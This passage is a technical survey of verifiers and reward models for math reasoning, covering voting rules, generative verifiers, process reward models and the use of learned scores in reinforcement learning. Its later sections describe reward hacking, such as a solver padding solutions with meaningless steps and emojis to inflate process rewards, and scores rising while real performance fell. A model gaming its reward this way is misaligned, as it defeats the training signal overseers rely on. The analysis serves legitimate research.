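The choice of f needs care with Bradley-Terry scores because the loss doesn't fix their zero point. If the reward model had scored all eight solutions five points higher, every σ would be close to 1, and the weighted vote would be almost a plain majority vote, returning 83 by 3.92 to 3.00. Exponential weights, f(r) = e^(βr), avoid this because adding a constant to the scores multiplies every total by the same factor. At β = 0 the rule is majority voting, and as β grows it approaches best-of-N. In the example, β = 1 gives 67 but β = 2 gives 66, so a developer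 has to tune β on problems with known answers.

Another rule, pessimistic verification, averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty for having few supporters:

$$\bar{r}_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1},$$

where r̄ₐ is the average score of the solutions that give answer a, nₐ is their number and α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 0 the answer with the best average wins, however rare it is, and with a very large α the rule becomes majority voting. If σ first converts the scores to values between 0 and 1, then α = 0.5 gives 0.55 for 67, 0.40 for 66 and 0.11 for 83. On the raw scores, the same α would let 66 win, so α has to suit the scale of the scores.

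### A 1.5B verifier for long reasoning

Kyle Montgomery, Sijun Tan and colleagues tested both rules on the long solutions of reasoning models in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (October 2025). Their verifier closely follows the design of Qwen2.5-Math-RM, with a two-layer scalar head on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They trained it with the listwise Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty of 0.005 times the average squared score. The penalty keeps the scores near zero, which should also give weighted voting a steadier zero point.

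Montgomery and colleagues built their training data from 32,000 problems in NuminaMath, which ranges from school exercises to olympiad problems. Ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each wrote one solution per problem, and the checker Math-Verify labelled the solutions. Dropping the lists whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect left 11,420 lists, about a thirtieth of the number used for AceMath-RM. One pass over them in batches of 32 takes fewer than 360 updates.

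A reasoning model first generates a long chain of thought, often with false starts, and then a shorter solution. Montgomery and colleagues removed the chain of thought in both training and testing, so the verifier scored only the solution. They also trained a version that took the full output as input, and it was less accurate with all three ways of using the scores. They suggest that the chain of thought adds more noise than signal.

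This may partly explain why AceMath-7B-RM did worse than voting in Yu and colleagues' test on long reasoning. Final write-ups look much more like the solutions AceMath-RM was trained on, and they are more likely to fit within the 4,096 tokens that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is configured for. But this explanation is a guess, because Montgomery and colleagues tested only their own verifier.

For the main tests, a 32B model from the same DeepSeek family generated solutions of up to 16,000 tokens each. The test sets were two years of AIME, LiveBench Math, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The figures show accuracy in per cent with 32 solutions per problem.

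| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Score-weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Choosing the solution with the highest verifier score did worse than voting on all three mathematics sets, by 5.8 points on AIME 2025. Combining the scores with voting did better than voting alone on every set, by between 0.5 and 2.5 points, so the scores contain information that the vote lacks.

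The published margins of error, about half a point on AIME, account only for the random choice of 32 solutions from a pool of 128, not for the small number of problems. On AIME 2025, the 2.5-point lead over voting is less than one problem out of 30. The agreement across the four problem sets is better evidence, particularly the result on GPQA, because the verifier was trained only on mathematics problems.

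The combined methods also stayed ahead of voting when Montgomery and colleagues varied N from 2 to 128, leading by 2.2 to 5.6 points on AIME. Best-of-N levelled off and eventually declined as N grew. Voting is particularly weak at N = 2, since two different answers always tie. With four solutions on AIME 2024, the combined methods reached 79.7%, 3.7 points above voting. Their lead held for solvers from 1.5B to 32B parameters and when the software cut the thinking short.

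### What the 15-point lead measures

The solutions are long and the verifier is small, so scoring them takes almost no compute compared with generating them. Montgomery and colleagues compared the verifier with Heimdall, a 32B generative verifier. The table shows the compute used for 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem, with times for one H100 GPU.

| Task | Arithmetic operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
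| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 s |
| Scoring them with the 1.5B verifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 s |
| One written assessment of each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | not reported |
| Two written assessments of each | about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 s |

Scoring adds 2% to the arithmetic and about 0.1% to the time. A written assessment takes more arithmetic than the solution it assesses.

With a budget of 13.8 minutes per problem, the scores combined with voting beat Heimdall, a generative verifier, by 15.3 points on AIME 2025. The size of this lead depends heavily on the exact budget. By the published timings, writing one solution and assessing it twice takes 13.75 minutes, and doing the same for two solutions takes 13.9. So Heimdall has one or two candidates to choose from, while the small verifier can choose among 16 in 13.1 minutes. Most of the 15.3 points must come from having more solutions, and plain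 voting would achieve much of the same gain.

At 15.7 minutes, Heimdall has four candidates and the lead shrinks to 2.8 points. Above 22.5 minutes, generative verification performs better. About 24 minutes is enough for either eight solutions with two assessments each or 32 solutions with scores, and the eight assessed solutions give the better result.

These times depend on the hardware. One processor writes four solutions in nearly the same time as one (288 seconds against 273) because it works on them in parallel. Counting arithmetic operations avoids this effect and shows a less dramatic difference between the methods. Scores with voting lead by 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶, and generative verification with two assessments per solution overtakes them at 2.2 × 10¹⁶. That budget is enough for about 35 scored solutions or about nine assessed twice. With one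 assessment per solution, generative verification did not catch up within 128 solutions.

The two verifiers also differ about twentyfold in size. The comparison therefore shows how well a user can verify solutions on a given budget, but not whether written assessments are a better way to judge solutions than scores from an equally large model.

### Generative verifiers

The methods differ most in how much text they have to write, since writing is slow and reading is fast.

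| Selector | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | final answers | nothing |
| Outcome reward model | each solution | nothing |
| Process reward model | each solution | nothing |
| Generative verifier | each solution | one or more assessments per solution |
| Generative selection | all solutions together | one comparison for the whole set |

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained language models with ordinary next-token prediction to judge solutions. The simplest version uses the probability of "Yes" as its score and performed about as well as a scalar verifier or slightly better. The stronger version, GenRM-CoT, writes out a check of the solution before it answers, and its score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 such checks.

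Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues generated the training checks with another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They gave it a solution with the right answer to compare against, and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. A 7B verifier trained on these checks reached 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 87.8% when the checks were generated without the comparison solution.

In one test problem, a songwriter spends four hours writing, two hours recording and 90 minutes editing, and the question is what percentage of the time went on editing. One solution correctly calculates the total as 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12% instead of 20%. A scalar verifier gave this solution a probability of 0.841 of being correct, perhaps because it looks orderly. GenRM-CoT detected the mixed units and gave it 0.250.

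A 9B verifier choosing among 16 solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.0% for a single solution to 93.4%. Although it had never trained on competition problems, it also raised accuracy on MATH500 from 28.0% to 44.6% with 32 solutions. It matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 accuracy on MATH500 with 6.4 times fewer solutions, so writing out a check of each solution seems to transfer to harder problems better than a learned score does.

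That saving is only in the number of solutions. Five solutions with 32 checks each require 160 written checks, whereas the scalar verifier needed 32 solutions and 32 forward passes. Fewer checks would still have helped, since averaging two was already better than using the single most likely one. The scalar verifier was trained by cross-entropy classification, so the experiment does not test the listwise Bradley-Terry loss. Montgomery and colleagues cite an analysis by Singhi and colleagues in which generative verification can need up to eight times as much compute as voting to match it.

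Newer generative verifiers can also run code. The verifier built by Zhang, Fu and colleagues makes two passes over a solution, one following the steps from the problem to the answer and the other working back from the answer to check whether it meets the problem's conditions. Both passes can run Python to test a calculation. The table gives best-of-128 accuracy in per cent on the same candidates.

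| Verifier | Type | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 8B | outcome | 53.8 | 87.6 | 36.7 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | outcome | 55.4 | 91.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | process | 70.2 | 95.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | generative | 72.4 | 92.2 | 36.7 |
| Agentic Verifier, 4B | generative, with Python | 79.0 | 93.3 | 53.3 |

Zhang, Fu and colleagues claim a lead of 25.2 points over the best outcome reward models. That figure matches their lead over Skywork-V2 on MATH500, but their lead over the stronger INF-ORM is 23.6 points. More importantly, the outcome models in the test were built for general preferences, and such models do poorly on mathematics. The test did not include Qwen2.5-Math-RM or AceMath-RM. The maths-trained process reward model, which also needs only one pass per solution, scored 8.8 points below their method on MATH500 and 2.1 points above it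 on GSM8K. Their method's extra computation seems to help on the harder problems.

### Comparing all the solutions at once

A generative verifier judges each solution separately, so it can't use the disagreements between them. In generative selection, a language model reads all the candidates in one prompt, reasons about them and chooses the best. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B to do this, rewarding it for choosing a correct solution.

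The training set had 37,000 problems that the same model solves less than half the time. Each prompt contained between two and 16 solutions, with at least one and at most half of them correct. This makes a plain vote a poor strategy in training, because the correct answer never has more than half the votes.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with eight solutions per problem. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The selector is always the trained 1.7B model.

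| Solver | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Voting | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 |
| | Generative selection | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 |
| | Pass@8 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Voting | 83.8 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| | Generative selection | 85.8 | 78.3 | 56.3 |
| | Pass@8 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

On average over the three contests, selection closes 34% of the gap between voting and pass@8 for the 1.7B solver. It closes 43% for the 8B solver, even though the selector, trained only on its own solutions, is much smaller than that solver. Training was necessary to beat voting, since the untrained 1.7B model scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 with the same prompt, well below the vote.

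The lead over voting on AIME is only about two points, or roughly half a problem, which is similar to the lead score-weighted voting had in Montgomery and colleagues' tests. It is larger on HMMT, where the right answer is less often the most common one. Toshniwal and colleagues did not include an outcome reward model in their comparison, so no direct result shows which approach is better at selecting answers.

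In generative selection, the model writes one comparison of at most about 16,000 tokens for the whole set, or 2,000 per candidate when N = 8. This is far fewer tokens than a long assessment of each solution, but far more than a scalar score. The prompt must also hold every candidate, and training prompts were at most 16,000 tokens long. With 128 solutions, a user would have to split them into groups and run several rounds, while a reward model can score any number one at a time.

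### Process reward models as selectors

A process reward model takes about as much compute per candidate as an outcome reward model of the same size, because one pass scores all the steps. Its training labels are more expensive, however. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests what those labels add by training the same 4B design on step labels, on outcome labels and on both.

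At each step, their model estimates the probability α that the step breaks an argument that was sound so far, and the probability β that it repairs one that was not. If p is the probability that the argument was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β. The solution's score is the probability after the last step, so a label for the final answer can also train the estimates for earlier steps.

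The step labels were human annotations from PRM800K, OpenAI's public dataset, and the outcome labels came from the training data of AceMath-RM. Selection accuracy is the average on MATH500 over six solvers and N = 8 to 128. Beam search uses the scores to decide which unfinished solutions to continue. The last column is the F1 score for finding the first wrong step.

| Training labels | Selection | Beam search | Finding the first error |
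|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 |

Adding human step labels to the outcome labels improved the choice among finished solutions by only 0.2 points, but improved error location by 9.6 points. The first result extends the near-tie that Uesato and colleagues found on grade-school problems to harder ones, but the amounts of data were unequal. Gan and colleagues used only a fifth of PRM800K, and when they combined the two kinds of label, each batch held three times as many outcome examples as step examples. More step labels might have narrowed the gap or reversed it, as OpenAI's earlier results on competition problems suggest.

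Training on outcome labels also worked better than training on step labels for judging a reasoning model's solutions. On solutions from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a conventional process reward model trained on the human step labels chose correctly 46.0% of the time, worse than picking one at random (51.6%). A model trained to predict the final outcome after every step reached 62.4%. The older step labels describe short solutions, and a reasoning model's long text may be too different from them.

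Developers can also derive step scores from final-answer labels alone. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assume that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong. They first trained a model to predict the final label from its single most suspicious step. Its predictions soon depended only on the last step, because the text up to that point contains the whole solution, so it was effectively an outcome reward model. Averaging over the steps, with more weight on the suspicious ones, prevented this.

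On MATH500, Jia and colleagues' selector averaged 55.2% across three solvers and three values of N, against 50.2% for voting. With 64 solutions, the gain over voting was 12.6 points for Mistral-7B (the weakest solver), 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. They did not test a plain outcome reward model on these candidates, so it is unclear how much the step scores contribute.

How a model learns from outcomes may also affect its accuracy at large N. Bao and colleagues trained a 4B model by copying each solution's final label to all its steps, and its accuracy on College Math and MATH500 fell as N rose from 2 to 64. A model with the same backbone, trained with credit divided unequally among the steps, kept improving. But when Gan and colleagues copied labels in the same way, using a 4B backbone and AceMath-RM's training data, the resulting model averaged 73.9% on MATH500 over N = 8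 to 128, only half a point below their own model. Bao and colleagues had trained on an older set of solutions, so the decline they found may be due more to the training data than to copying the labels.

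## Using the score to train a solver

A reward model can also help train the solver, so that a single solution is right more often. Yang and colleagues used their reward model to help choose solutions for fine-tuning the Qwen2.5-Math solvers, and they used its score as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and NVIDIA later left learned scores out of reinforcement learning for mathematics. DeepSeek did so because a solver can learn to get high scores without solving the problem.

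### Choosing solutions for fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, a solver learns to imitate worked solutions. Yang and colleagues had about 580,000 English and 500,000 Chinese problems. Some came with reference answers, while others were new variations on existing problems and had none. They collected solutions in rounds. In each round, the best solver so far wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model helped to decide which to keep:

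- If a problem had a reference answer, they kept the highest-scoring solutions among those that reached it.
- If it had none, they used weighted voting to find the most plausible answer, then kept the highest-scoring solutions that reached that answer.

The final set had 2 million English solutions and 500,000 Chinese ones. For solutions that run Python code, they used reference answers and majority voting, without scores.

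With a reference answer, a bad score does little harm because the score only chooses among correct solutions. Without one, a wrong answer can win the vote, and the second step then selects the highest-scoring solutions that reach it. The next solver is trained on those solutions, and the next reward model starts from a fine-tuned solver, so a mistake that the reward model fails to detect can persist from round to round. Yang and colleagues don't report a comparison with a solver fine-tuned on randomly chosen correct solutions, so the benefit of selecting by score is unknown.

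### A reward that combines the score and the answer check

In reinforcement learning, the solver writes its own solutions, each solution receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Yang and colleagues took the problems from the reward model's training set. Fine-tuned solvers attempted each problem eight times, and the team kept the 66,000 problems with two to five correct attempts, excluding those too hard to learn from or already mastered.

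The reward for a solution is

$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1),$$

where r_m is the reward model's score and r_v is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. A correct solution's reward is just σ(0.5 r_m), a number between 0 and 1, while an incorrect solution has 1 subtracted from that number. Four invented cases show the effect:

| Solution | Score | σ(0.5 × score) | Reward |
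|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high score | 4 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Correct, low score | −4 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Incorrect, high score | 4 | 0.881 | −0.119 |
| Incorrect, low score | −4 | 0.119 | −0.881 |

Correct solutions always get a positive reward and incorrect ones a negative reward, whatever their scores. The score only orders solutions within each of these two groups, but the reward model was never directly trained to do that.

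The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't use the rewards directly. The solver writes a group of solutions to one problem, 32 in this case, and the software converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This weakens the protection from the answer check, because a wrong solution has a positive advantage if its reward is above its group's average. For example, in a group of eight with two correct solutions, one wrong solution with a high score and five wrong ones with low scores, the high-scoring wrong solution can be above average, and training then makes it more likely. A group of 32 in the same proportions gives the same advantages.

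| Solution | Number | Advantage, combined reward | Advantage, answer check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, score 4 | 1 | 2.11 | 1.73 |
| Correct, score −4 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.73 |
| Incorrect, score 4 | 1 | 0.51 | −0.58 |
| Incorrect, score −4 | 5 | −0.70 | −0.58 |

Training with the combined reward makes the convincing wrong solution more likely, whereas training with the answer check alone would make it less likely. The effect is self-limiting as long as the solver still finds correct solutions. If all six wrong solutions scored 4, the average reward would rise to 0.04, which would give them a negative advantage.

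When every solution in a group is wrong, the answer check gives them all the same reward, so the solver learns nothing from the check. The combined reward still trains the solver, but only towards higher scores. The problems Yang and colleagues chose make such groups rare. If the solver is right a quarter of the time, all 32 solutions are wrong in about one in 10,000 groups. Groups with only correct solutions become more common as the solver improves, and training on these also favours solutions based only on their scores.

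### How a solver can exploit the score

Best-of-N can make a given mistake at most N times as common, but reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from a solver that already makes the mistake more often. Getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward is called reward hacking. A check against a reference answer is much harder to exploit, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from such checks as reliable and "not directly manipulable by the policy" (the solver).

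Di and colleagues had to limit the influence of the reward model's score when they trained a solver to write convincing wrong solutions. They capped scores at −3.5 and 3.5 and rounded them to one of eleven values, so that the solver could not keep gaining by raising its score. They also penalised badly formatted solutions, because the solver could otherwise have made its answer unreadable to have it counted as wrong.

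The logistic function in Qwen's reward has a similar effect to the cut-off. Raising a score from 0 to 4 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 8 to 12 adds less than 0.02.

### Adding a learned reward to the answer check

Yang and colleagues did not publish a run without the score, so their results don't show whether it adds anything to the answer check. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares several rewards on the same solver, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy on MATH in per cent, with greedy decoding and with random sampling.

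| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Answer check | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Answer check + outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Answer check + process reward model | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Answer check + limited process reward | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Adding the outcome reward model made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that its score, an estimate of correctness, adds little information when the training software can check correctness directly.

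Training with the process reward model seriously harmed the solver within one pass over the problems. The model gave a reward for each step, so the solver learned to write more steps. In one example, the solver worked through a problem about a number sequence and then kept adding meaningless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. Each of these steps scored only 0.1 or 0.2, but together they added up to a very large total. The limited version removed this incentive by capping each step's score and rewarding the differences between neighbouring steps' scores, so that the total no longer grew with the number of steps.

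An outcome reward model gives one score per solution, so a solver can't exploit it by adding up small rewards. But Gao and colleagues' result for the outcome reward model may not apply to Qwen2.5-Math-RM, because they trained theirs with cross-entropy instead of a Bradley-Terry loss and it was the same size as the solver. Yang and colleagues used their 72B reward model for solvers of every size, and a model much larger than the solver might detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. Only a comparison of training runs with and without the Qwen2.5-Math-RM score could show whether the score helps.

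### The turn to rule-based rewards

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a solver, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without a learned reward (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, each using 512 solutions.

DeepSeek's researchers gave two reasons for avoiding neural reward models, both outcome and process, in reasoning tasks. They had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the models takes a lot of compute and complicates training. Scale increases the risk of reward hacking because a solver that writes over five million solutions has many chances to find a flaw in the reward.

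DeepSeek's published example is a reward model for helpfulness, not mathematics, with a scalar head trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to general requests. As the solver trained against it, the reward rose while the solver's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek still used this kind of reward for general requests when training the final R1 model, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the second round of reinforcement learning. The example shows that a solver can exploit a scalar reward model, but not how quickly it would exploit one trained on correct and incorrect maths solutions.

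NVIDIA also changed its approach. Liu and colleagues had trained the AceMath solvers by fine-tuning alone and used AceMath-RM to choose among finished solutions. Five months later, all five researchers co-authored *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The project kept AceMath's rule-based answer checker but not its reward model. Chen and colleagues write that learned rewards had brought limited gains in mathematics because reward modelling is hard there.

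The two starting solvers had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table shows their average percentage accuracy over 64 attempts per problem, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Solver | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.5 → 69.0 | 39.0 → 53.6 |
| 14B | 69.7 → 78.6 | 50.2 → 67.4 |

These are large gains for single solutions, but Chen and colleagues did not test AceMath-RM as a reward, so the results don't show that it would have done worse. It would also have been awkward to use because their solvers wrote up to 32,768 tokens, eight times the limit in the configuration of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model family behind AceMath-7B-RM. The rule-based checker needed only the final answer and checked 1,024 answers in about four seconds. NVIDIA continued with reinforcement learning in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), alongside further work on fine-tuning.

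### Problems without a checkable answer

A rule-based reward restricts which problems a solver can train on. Chen and colleagues removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and problems with long or complex answers, which left about 49,000 problems. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of problem such filters remove, with an equation, a set or a matrix as the answer. In one of their examples, a rule-based checker failed to match −4in with −4ni.

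Training a 4B solver on these problems with the rule-based checker Math-Verify raised its average over several benchmarks only from 13.3% to 16.3%. The average reached 31.8% when GPT-OSS-120B, a large language model, compared the answers instead. On a dataset of mostly numerical answers, the choice of checker changed the result by less than two points.

These runs still used reference answers. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 hard-to-check problems, using rewards computed without reference answers. They compared scalar reward models with language models that write a judgement before giving a score. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five contests.

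| Source of the reward | Type | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 35.20 |
| Athene-RM, 8B | scalar | 29.75 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | scalar | 35.96 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | scalar | 36.12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | written judgement | 35.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | written judgement | 38.84 |
| Qwen3-32B | written judgement | 41.88 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | written judgement | 43.41 |

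With AceMath-7B-RM as the only reward and no answer check, the solver improved by only 0.9 points. The solver improved by 3.6 points when it judged its own solutions, even though it is much smaller than AceMath-7B-RM. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, because the solver's training solutions were limited to 4,096 tokens.

The comparison favours written judgements, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The Qwen3 models are newer than AceMath-RM and probably better at mathematics. The Llama judge, which is also older than the Qwen3 models, did slightly worse than AceMath-RM. A fair test would put a scalar head on Qwen3-32B and train it on the same data as the best judge.

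The judge's training data affected the result. The best judge was trained on Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, which GPT-OSS-120B had labelled as correct or incorrect. Judges trained in the same way on solutions from Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B led to 41.1% and 40.4%, respectively, both slightly below the untrained Qwen3-32B. AceMath-RM was also trained on other solvers' solutions, so a scalar model trained on the current solver's solutions might give a better reward too.

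*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) suggests that a good judge can train a solver almost as well as an answer check, at least in short runs. After 100 updates with a judge whose confidence was calibrated, a solver's score on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the reference answers gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the judge and the reference answers runs from −1.75 to 1.50 points. But 100 updates may be too few for a solver to learn to exploit a judge's errors, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training was about a hundred times as long.

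*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that training on 1,400 maths problems gave better results with a judge that had a list of typical reasoning errors than with a judge that had no list or with an answer check. The judge with the list worked best when combined with a penalty for very short reasoning.

A reward model can also write out its reasoning before returning a scalar score. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains the written reasoning to make the score more accurate. The resulting model predicted preferences better than scalar and generative reward models did and worked better as a reward in training, but it has to generate text for every solution it scores.
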